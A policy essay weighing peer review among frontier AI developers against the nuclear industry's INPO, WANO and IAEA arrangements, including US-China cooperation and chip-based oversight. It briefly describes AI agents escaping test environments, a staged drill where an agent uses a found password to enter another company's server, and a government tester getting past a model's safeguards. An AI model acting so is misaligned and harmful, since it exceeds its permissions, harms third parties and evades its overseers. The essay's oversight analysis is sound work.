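A month before the visit, reviewers stage an emergency on a sealed copy of A's systems, as INPO does on a plant's simulator. An AI agent finds a working password and starts logging in to another company's server. The engineer on duty sees an alert after 50 minutes but cannot stop the agent, because only the team that launched it has permission, and nobody on that team answers until morning.

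In the first week on site, a reviewer from B sits with the staff who read alerts and finds a nine-day backlog. A reviewer from C learns that managers shortened a safety test before three of the last five releases. A's representative explains that one of those tests duplicated another, so the team drops that test from its notes. In the second week, the reviewers look for a common cause and learn that A's head of safety reports to the executive responsible for launch dates. When a check would delay a launch, the launch usually goes ahead, and nobody records who decided. The team reports this as an area for improvement.

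The reviewers could find all this without knowing how A trains its models. Engineers from B and C would know where to look because they face similar deadlines. An auditor with a checklist might have confirmed only that A had a head of safety, an alert system and a written test procedure.

Peer review among AI developers becomes difficult when a reviewer from company B asks to watch the meeting where company A's managers decide whether a new model is ready. She would learn the launch date and what the model can do. This information is valuable to B, and sharing it could cause antitrust problems for both companies. If A keeps her out, the review team has to rely on A's own account of its most important safety decisions.

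### What would have to change

In 2011, a US nuclear utility could receive reviewers from 25 other nuclear companies, few of which could have used what the reviewers saw to take its customers. There are about five leading AI developers, so any reviewer on loan from one of the others would come from a direct competitor.

Finding enough people would be manageable. A 20-person team on INPO's 2011 pattern would include about seven peers who join for one visit. Reviewing five developers once a year would take about 35 such peers, or seven from each developer. If each peer served for five or six weeks, their combined time would be less than one full-time job per company. Staff on longer loans would be a bigger problem. An engineer on a two-year loan from one developer could see inside each of its four rivals twice and then return to work there.

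The body would therefore need permanent staff for anything that involved unreleased models or training methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Rivals' staff could still examine subjects with little commercial value, such as emergency drills, alert handling and whether employees feel able to raise concerns. Other reviewers could come from Hugging Face, or from government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which found a way past all the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. But if outsiders like these replaced all the rivals' staff, the reviews would be third-party assessments rather than peer reviews.

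Reviews of AI developers would also need tighter security than INPO's. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file a reviewer opens, using supervised reading rooms and vetting reviewers as carefully as new employees.

INPO's timetable is too slow for reviewing models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 within a year, so a 24-month cycle would skip several versions. INPO's final report also arrives six months after the visit, when the developer may already have replaced the model. Reporting lines change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose examining matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, reviewing a company again after a major release or serious incident, and using software to monitor the parts that change fastest.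 Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer did. For Developer A, that could mean a yearly management review and a short return visit within weeks of a serious incident.

INPO removes names from the lessons it shares. In a body of five AI developers, this would not hide which one a lesson came from, since each recipient would have only four candidates. The body could combine lessons from several visits before circulating them, but it would have to send urgent warnings immediately.

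The review body would also need a way to make A act on its report. Suppose A accepts the report but keeps its head of safety under the launch executive. A compliance reviewer could object only if A's framework had promised otherwise, and a standards body that tests models could still approve A's next model. Under the accord, the independent committee of A's board should insist on the change, but nobody outside the company could force it to. A mutual insurer could raise A's premium or refuse to renew its cover. If Congress created a regulator with power over releases, the review body could report A to it, as INPO can turn to the NRC.

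## Peer review across rival states

The review bodies proposed so far would have members that answer mainly to the US government. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not, and they could also produce a dangerous model. WANO is the best precedent for peer review between rival states. Its founders came from both sides of the Cold War, and its members now include operators on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

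### How Soviet and Western operators got into each other's plants

The Soviet Union had reasons to keep foreigners away from its reactors. Its engineers had developed the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, from reactors that made plutonium for bombs. But in August 1986 Soviet scientists described the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna, although they played down the reactor's design faults. A little over a year after the accident, executives from 29 countries met in Paris to plan what became WANO, as Zack Pate recalled at the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). Pate, the INPO president who had pressed Philadelphia Electric's directors, was WANO's chairman by 2002.

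Operators exchanged visits before they reviewed one another. OPPD, the utility that owned the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, first received Soviet visitors there in September 1991, including the director of WANO's Moscow centre. In July 1992, six managers from the Hatch plant in Georgia visited Smolensk, a Russian plant with three RBMK reactors. Their jobs, listed in the Nuclear News article *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange*, included running operations, maintenance, training and radiation protection, much the same areas that peer reviewers cover. WANO carried out two trial reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993, and Pate said that the hosts' favourable reports slowly won over other members.

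Governments already allowed their engineers to discuss civilian reactors. Both superpowers presented reactor research at a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, and around 1990 the NRC and the Soviet regulator exchanged inspectors. Staff at every level of the Soviet agency complained to the American inspectors that it could not get design weaknesses corrected. WANO has kept to civilian plants. When Iran joined in March 2002, Pate said that WANO helps any country whose plant serves the public and is "not a weapons plant".

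The operators did not compete either, since Hatch and Smolensk sold electricity on different continents. But they shared the consequences of an accident, which Meserve expected to affect public opinion everywhere.

Operators of Soviet-designed plants also stood to gain money and equipment. In July 1992 the G7 countries agreed on a programme to make these reactors safer, and the following year they set up a fund for it at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Western governments could then use their aid to press for changes that WANO could only recommend.

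Chernobyl's Unit 3, which was still running in the late 1990s, needed that pressure. A WANO team found what Pate called "really troublesome situations" there. WANO's board asked the plant to give the IAEA a summary of the report and informed the G7's safety representatives. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements. The reactor closed in December 2000 after years of negotiation over Western aid. Pate presented the disclosure as a rare departure from confidentiality, but it was also when a review had the most force.

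Language was a practical problem. Pate described a review of Finland's Loviisa plant, which has Russian-designed reactors. About nine of the 16 or so reviewers came from the Moscow centre's members, and the rest from Western Europe, North America and Asia. The team worked in Russian and wrote the final report in English. Pate warned that regional centres sometimes preferred to staff teams entirely from their own region.

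Operators also kept in touch when governments did not. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, yet in 2002 their operators both belonged to the same two WANO centres, Tokyo and Atlanta. The head of India's nuclear operator chaired the Tokyo centre's board while the NRC had suspended its safety talks with India.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Ukrainian and Russian operators went on reviewing each other after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Neftegaz.RU's *WANO experts score a high level of safety and reliability* describes five experts from Russia, Ukraine and Armenia checking how the Smolensk plant had responded to a review in 2017. But Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator, was already moving towards WANO's Paris centre. In February 2017 the Paris and Moscow centres jointly reviewed its Rivne plant, the first time two centres had done so. In October 2019 Energoatom agreed that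 Paris would handle all its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in early March. On 31 March, WANO's board approved Energoatom's application to move the company and all its plants from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, according to an Energoatom announcement carried in Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The Chernobyl plant, which no longer generates power, followed in July. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), the plant complained that the Moscow centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's actions.

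WANO mostly supported the IAEA. Its first statement on the war endorsed the IAEA's appeal for restraint, and a later one backed the IAEA's demands for a protection zone around Zaporizhzhia and an end to the shelling there. In October 2022 its board resolved to "maintain WANO unity in supporting the Zaporizhzhia power plant" and called on "all parties" to help stabilise it. The wording quoted in World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* does not blame Russia. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review at once but could not until its staff would be safe.

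Peer review therefore failed at the plant that needed it most, because reviewers need a safe site and a host. It is also unclear who the host would be. The plant moved to WANO's Paris centre with Energoatom, but Rosenergoatom, the Russian state operator and also a WANO member, set up a subsidiary to run it. European regulators called the seizure void, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*. All six reactors have been shut down for more than four years. Russia's regulator has licensed three of them and is considering a fourth, as nuclear-news' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026) reported in November. Energoatom still works with the Paris centre on its other plants. Energoatom (2026) said Rivne, Khmelnytskyi and South Ukraine had finished WANO-style self-evaluations in late 2025 and would join WANO's enhanced monitoring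 this year.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of mostly wealthy countries, suspended Russia in the spring of 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*. The EUR Association, through which European utilities agree on requirements for new reactors, suspended Rosenergoatom. WANO did not suspend it, and WANO's *Governance and structure* shows Rosenergoatom's head, Alexander Shutikov, on the governing board with INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard. This is partly because WANO's rules give a seat to the chief executive of each regional centre's largest member.

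Reviews of Russian plants have continued. In July 2026 a 13-person team from the Moscow centre finished a two-week review of the *Akademik Lomonosov*, Russia's floating nuclear plant in the Arctic. *The World's Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant*, an Atom Media release from Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, said that the team found fewer areas for improvement than reviewers had in 2022. It called the team international but did not name the members' countries, mentioning only that a Chinese representative had joined a review of the plant's offices in St Petersburg. An earlier follow-up team included Chinese and Russian experts. Russia also still admits the IAEA, which reviewed two reactors at Novovoronezh in January 2025.

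WANO's defenders can fairly say that expelling Rosenergoatom would have deprived foreign operators of information about one of the world's largest reactor fleets. But WANO kept its rival members largely by letting them work separately, and this weakened scrutiny. In 2002 a Moscow-centre review could include Americans and Spaniards, but the public accounts of reviews in Russia since the invasion mention only Russian and Chinese reviewers. The floating plant belongs to Rosenergoatom, whose head helps govern WANO, and the plant's director used its review result to claim that it ranked with Russia's best plants.

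### Chinese operators in WANO

Chinese operators are spread across WANO's regional centres because companies often join the centre that knows their type of reactor. In 2002 China belonged to the Paris centre, because its Daya Bay plant used French technology, and to the Tokyo centre. Today Zhang Yi, chairman of the company that runs Russian-designed reactors at Tianwan, sits on WANO's governing board for the Moscow centre, and Zhengyu Zou, general manager of China National Nuclear Power, represents the Tokyo centre. China Huaneng, a state-owned power company, is listed as a member of the Atlanta centre, which INPO runs. WANO plans to turn its Shanghai office into a fifth centre, which would give Chinese operators a base of their own but could also reduce their contact with foreign reviewers.

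Suspicion about military use has not ended this cooperation. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to China General Nuclear, one of China's largest nuclear operators, accusing it of seeking American technology for military purposes. Chinese companies stayed in WANO. Export restrictions are compatible with WANO membership because a reviewer can ask how a plant plans its repairs without sharing a reactor's design. US export rules reflect this difference by offering a quicker route to approval for help with the operational safety of foreign civilian plants.

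### Contacts between the United States and China on AI

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful, but it did not let either country see inside the other's AI laboratories.

Scientists have met more often. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. At their July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, they called on governments to require developers to provide safety assurances before deploying powerful systems. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Chinese experts also contributed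 to the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on 33 countries. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023.

Chinese developers have made safety promises that resemble those of their US rivals. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI joined Western companies in making commitments that included publishing a safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw this as a sign of convergence with the West. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning of a danger and "red lines" that a model must not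 cross. A reviewer could compare these lines with the thresholds in US frameworks. But written promises are weak evidence of how a company behaves, as the chemical industry's experience in the 1990s showed.

Joint testing is the weakest area of cooperation between the US and China. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of government AI testers, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on its own in 2025, as anyone can when a company publishes its models for download. It found them much easier to hijack than leading US models. The evaluation had little in common with the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run on each other's models, and it read more like a warning to customers.

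### Chips, copied answers and weapons

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, say unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

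Export controls alone do not rule out safety exchanges. Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc until 1994, five years after nuclear operators founded WANO. But the G7 was also paying to improve Soviet-designed reactors, whereas the US government is trying to hold Chinese developers back and has offered them little in return for openness.

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is closer to the companies' daily work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers commonly distill their own models, so the complaint is about permission and scale. The dispute makes cooperation difficult because the companies that would have to trust a Chinese reviewer believe that Chinese companies have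 already copied from them. Anthropic also bars majority Chinese-owned companies from using its services.

Frontier AI differs from nuclear power most in its military value. Rosatom does both civilian and military work, and a think tank cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's nuclear giant controls massive weapons production ecosystem ignored by sanctions* counted 21 Rosatom entities involved in making weapons. But a power reactor is not itself a weapon, so a visitor can inspect one without seeing any weapons work. A single AI model, however, can both write advertisements and plan a cyberattack. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of Meta's freely available models.

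### Which exchanges carry the least risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge cooperation by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. Applying these tests to the parts of a peer review gives roughly this order, from least to most risky.

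| Exchange | What a rival could gain | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Knowledge of a weakness before the developer fixes it | Report after the repair, and leave out deliberate attacks |
| Test methods | A way to prepare models for the test, or hints about weapons | Share procedures but not the questions |
| Management practice | A guide to where a company's defences are thin | Describe practices in general, in writing or at meetings |
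| Visits | Technical ideas, contacts and openings for espionage | Use a neutral site and staff from third countries |
| Model access | Answers to copy, or the model itself | Test through a trusted institute, with a limit on questions |

**Incident reports.** Meserve wanted a universal network for nuclear operating experience that would cover near misses and minor events as well as accidents. AI developers could similarly share reports of agents that escape a test environment. A Chinese developer could look for the fault that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face without learning how OpenAI trains them. But some reports would contain accusations against the recipient's own government. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and a full account of how Anthropic detected the group would help it avoid detection in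 future. Nuclear operators handle safety through WANO and security through another institute. AI developers could also separate the two and start with accidents.

Test methods are almost as easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues thought common protocols were among the most suitable areas for cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes to a prompt can alter the results, so both countries would gain from better methods. The main objection is that Demis Hassabis's plan calls for secret tests, and a test shared with a rival is no longer secret. A test for biological weapons could also show which steps are hardest. Countries could share rules on how many times to repeat a test or how to report the result without either problem.

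WANO's members mainly exchange management practices, which have little commercial value. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), and found common ground on subjects such as reliability and transparency. But a frank account of which alerts staff don't read would interest a hostile intelligence service. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a US House committee on competition with China argued that DeepSeek's user data is within reach of the Chinese state, and Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work. A Chinese reviewer might therefore be unable to keep the confidentiality promise that INPO's members make. Chinese companies could raise a similar objection to US reviewers, since US agencies can also demand information.

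Visits offer more. Pate thought that about half the benefit of a peer review came from the host's preparations, and the rest from the findings and the fresh ideas that reviewers took home. Preparing would help an AI developer too, even if visitors saw only a meeting room and an emergency drill. But export controls are meant to stop foreign reviewers from taking home ideas from a competitor's laboratory. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor can count as exporting it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the United States should use chip controls to keep a lead over China, and anyone who accepts that aim has reason to refuse such visits. A faster approval route for safety work, like the one for nuclear plants, would reduce the legal risk but not the commercial risk.

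Giving a rival state's testers access to models is the most useful exchange for finding dangerous abilities and the hardest to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of government institutes would oversee audits of the most powerful models and of their developers' security and governance. They see the two kinds of audit as complementary, since a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. But a tester who can ask a model enough questions can copy part of what it has learned, as Anthropic's complaint about distillation shows. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so US testers can examine them without permission. Chinese testers have no such access to the leading US models, so a reciprocal arrangement would require far more of the American side.

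## Alongside or instead of an intergovernmental agency

Scholefield and colleagues want government institutes to oversee audits of the most powerful AI models under a treaty. Such a treaty might seem to make peer review among developers unnecessary, or the reverse. Nuclear power has had both an intergovernmental agency and an international industry body for peer review since 1989, and they have divided the work.

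### Who does what in nuclear power

Each operator is responsible for the safety of its own plants, which a national regulator such as the NRC licenses and can close. Internationally, governments work through the IAEA and operators through WANO.

The IAEA's statute gives it two jobs: setting safety standards and running safeguards, which are checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material and equipment to military use. Most countries have agreed by treaty to admit its safeguards inspectors, but it needs a country's invitation to inspect a plant's safety. Meserve pointed out this limit in 2009 and noted that the agency had no authority even to recommend penalties. Its safety services received about 8 percent of its regular budget. He wanted governments to let the agency inspect plants when it chose, mainly to check that national regulators were doing their job, but he expected this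 to take many years of negotiation. Governments still have not agreed to it.

Governments question one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since October 1996. Each country reports on how it keeps its plants safe, the others send written questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The NRC prepares the US report, which includes a chapter by INPO. Governments call this peer review, but it does not include plant visits.

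According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 of the 98 parties attended the meeting in April 2026. The parties had sent one another 5,481 questions, and only 79 went unanswered. Thirteen parties filed no report and 33 asked no questions, but none of the 13 has a nuclear power plant. The lack of any penalty for a country with a poor record is a more serious weakness.

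One party, evidently Ukraine, told the meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. WANO has been unable to review that plant, Zaporizhzhia. The IAEA has stationed experts there since September 2022, after its director general negotiated with both Ukraine and Russia. An association of companies would have found it hard to get both governments to agree.

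### An IAEA mission and a WANO review

The IAEA's nearest equivalent to a WANO peer review is a visit by an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART). In both, visiting experts interview staff, watch work and check their notes with a counterpart at the plant. The two differ mainly in who can start a review and who can read it, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* and WANO's start-up guide.

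| | IAEA mission | WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The government | The operator, which must host reviews as a member |
| How often | When the government asks | About every four years |
| Standard | IAEA safety standards | WANO's performance objectives |
| Scope | Areas that the IAEA and the host agree on beforehand | The areas in WANO's objectives, including crews on the simulator |
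| Who reads the report | The government, the regulator, the operator and the IAEA, then others after 90 days unless the government objects | The operator and WANO, with results on a members-only website |
| Follow-up | Three to five team members return after about 18 months | A smaller team returns after about two years |

WANO reviews all its members but does not make the results public, whereas the IAEA often publishes its reports but sends a review team only when a government invites one. A government that fears the result can therefore avoid an IAEA review. According to an IAEA brochure, governments asked for more missions after Fukushima, so demand depends partly on how recently an accident has happened.

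IAEA missions are particularly useful to countries that are new to nuclear power. Bangladesh is building its first plant, at Rooppur, and an IAEA team spent two and a half weeks there at the government's request before the first reactor began commercial operation, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *IAEA experts assess safety at Rooppur nuclear power plant in Bangladesh*. The country's regulator automatically receives the IAEA team's report, but would see a WANO report only if the operator chose to share it.

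WANO and the IAEA also try not to duplicate each other's work. WANO staff may join an IAEA mission to a plant that is about to start up. If WANO's regional centre can see the IAEA's report, it may narrow its own review.

### Supplement, substitute or forerunner

A peer-review body can relate to a government agency in three ways:

- It is a **supplement** if both work at the same time on different tasks, as WANO and the IAEA do.
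- It is a **substitute** if governments rely on it and create no agency, or let an existing one shrink.
- It is a **forerunner** if it comes first and an agency later takes over its standards, staff or duties.

Supporters of using industry peer review alongside an intergovernmental agency assume that practitioners notice things officials miss, that officials can compel a company that ignores its peers, and that neither group does less because the other exists. The Peach Bottom case supports the first two assumptions, since INPO diagnosed weak supervision at the plant early and the NRC forced the company to act. The third gets less attention, although an agency short of money has an obvious reason to leave work to an industry body that seems to be doing it well.

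Those who favour industry peer review over an intergovernmental agency can point to the industry's speed and expertise, and to the fact that companies need no treaty. Operators founded WANO three years after Chernobyl, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety took ten years to come into force. But WANO did not finish reviewing every plant once until 2010. Governments can also act quickly when a treaty imposes only light obligations. Within six months of Chernobyl, they had adopted treaties on warning neighbours about an accident and on helping with the response.

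The IAEA also builds its review teams from practitioners around the world, so expertise is a weaker reason to prefer industry peer review than it may seem. A government body for AI could borrow staff in the same way, though they would have to come from very few companies.

Avoiding a treaty is the strongest of these advantages. Meserve thought a single international regulator was implausible and perhaps undesirable, because people near a plant want a politically accountable body to protect them and safety rules have to fit each country's laws. His reasons count much more strongly against an agency that replaces national regulators than against one that checks whether they do their work.

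Using peer review instead of an intergovernmental agency also has drawbacks that better peer review would not remove. An association of companies has no power over a company that stays out. Its reviewers come as partners and see mostly what the host shows them, which works for an operator that wants to improve but not for one that is deliberately breaking the rules. Its members also decide how much risk is acceptable, although other people bear much of the harm. Like the five firms in the earlier example, they have no financial reason to prevent damage they will not pay for, so even honest members would tend to set their standards too low. The Deepwater Horizon commission accepted self-policing only as a supplement to government oversight.

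Nuclear power offers no precedent for industry peer review as a forerunner to a public agency, because the public agencies came first. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the NRC already existed when the utilities created INPO. The nearest example is the accounting profession's standards committee, which took 28 years to become an independent board, under pressure from a regulator. A peer-review body for AI could give an agency resources such as test methods, definitions of incidents and trained reviewers. It could not share its confidential findings, probably its most valuable asset, unless members had agreed to that when they joined. Companies might also cite the body as proof that no agency was needed.

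### The NRC's cut in inspections

The United States is testing how far a regulator can rely on an industry's own scrutiny. On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, combined with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A typical two-reactor site will get about 1,250 hours a year, down from 2,012. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls the revisions the most substantial since the inspection programme began in 2000.

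Congress and President Trump had told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens. Its chair, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement that the plan would "right-size our oversight program". Camacho reported that Nieh defended the plan partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

The staff's case is mostly statistical. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported that the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Sudden shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Over the same period, inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent. King attributed the improvement partly to better maintenance and changes to the plants. At least two NRC inspectors will stay at each existing plant, and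 the agency will still inspect every subject it covered before.

Some people who know the agency well think the cuts are defensible. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning found few problems because operators had those subjects under control. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...* quotes Groom and Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, who said a reduction was not "evil" in itself but needed careful evaluation.

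The main weakness in the argument is that plants achieved this record while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, so it cannot show that they would do as well with 1,250. King conceded that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours are needed. The average number of serious inspection findings per year has also been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014, but part of that drop came from a change in how the NRC grades security problems.

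An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, given the industry's strong focus on safety, but did expect inspectors to miss things. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the situation to Fukushima, where the regulator had in effect let the operator police itself. She also thinks the United States no longer has an independent regulator, because the White House can now review the NRC's safety rules.

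Two changes in the staff's plan affect inspections for problems that have caused past failures. Inspectors will spend less time on boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse. The plan also drops the separate procedure for flood protection and moves its checks into the procedures on weather and equipment. Neither change is reckless, but both rely on good recent results, and Davis-Besse also had good ratings before the hole was found.

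INPO has also been sending full teams to plants less often, and it too cited the industry's improved performance as the reason. INPO and the regulator may each be relying on the other to notice a decline. A weaker regulator could also make INPO's reviews easier to ignore.

Security drills have moved further towards self-policing. On 3 April the NRC's commissioners approved plans to halve the resources spent on security inspections, according to the agency's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Since the attacks of September 2001, the NRC has staged a mock terrorist attack at every operating plant once every three years, under a programme that Congress required. By 2028 the operators will lead these drills while the NRC watches, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). This will not be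 peer review, because each operator will be testing its own guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the commissioners' decision in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

The cut is only a partial test of substitution, because the NRC can still close a plant and has kept the power to restore the hours if safety declines significantly. The commissioners expect an assessment by December 2028, and they directed the staff in their decision memo to consider after that whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating. Reviewing the agreement first would have been more prudent, because the NRC needs to know what INPO will tell it about individual plants if it is going to rely more on INPO.

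Nieh's argument also does not apply to the new reactor companies, most of which had not joined INPO when Camacho asked them. They have not yet shown the safety culture he credits existing operators with.

### Careless developers and hidden projects

No government inspects frontier developers the way the NRC inspects power plants, so a peer-review body among them would start out as a substitute for government inspection, whether or not anyone intended it. It could be somewhat useful on its own. Reviewers could tell a developer that its staff read alerts too slowly, or that it lets its agents submit forms to live websites during tests. The body could also warn other developers when one developer's agent escapes. In these cases the developer does not want to cause harm and benefits from being told.

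An industry peer review body could do little about a developer that doesn't join, or one that joins but trains its most dangerous model somewhere reviewers never go. It could do nothing about a government's secret military project. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency to address such problems in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Each government would be expected to know about every very large training run on its territory, and the agency would check that it did.

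The method depends on chips, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, housed in buildings that are hard to hide. Companies would tell their government before a large run, and the biggest data centres would report how heavily they use their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips picked at random. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors might eventually visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

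To encourage countries to join, Belfield proposes barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because only one to three companies carry out many steps of chip production, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods under export control.

This plan could reach projects that peer reviewers would never see, but Belfield says the case for it would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power or spread the work over many sites. A threat to withhold chips would also have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones, and would have less effect on China as it learned to make its own. Nuclear safeguards are similarly limited, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries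 keep their nuclear weapons, and those five accept safeguards only on civilian sites that they volunteer. An AI agency on the same pattern might leave out the military projects of the leading countries.

Inspectors backed by a treaty can also be shut out. In June 2026, a year after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA was still asking Iran to account for its enriched uranium and let inspections resume fully, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). But the agency could tell its member governments that Iran was breaking a binding agreement, and they could respond with sanctions, whereas a developers' association could only expel a member.

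Peer reviewers might still find evidence of a hidden project, such as a team whose computing budget is far larger than its declared work requires. Their promise of confidentiality would then protect the developer by keeping this evidence from everyone else. AI developers could copy INPO's rule that the regulator must learn of anything an operator is legally required to report, but the rule would work only if a law required developers to declare such projects and an agency existed to receive the reports.
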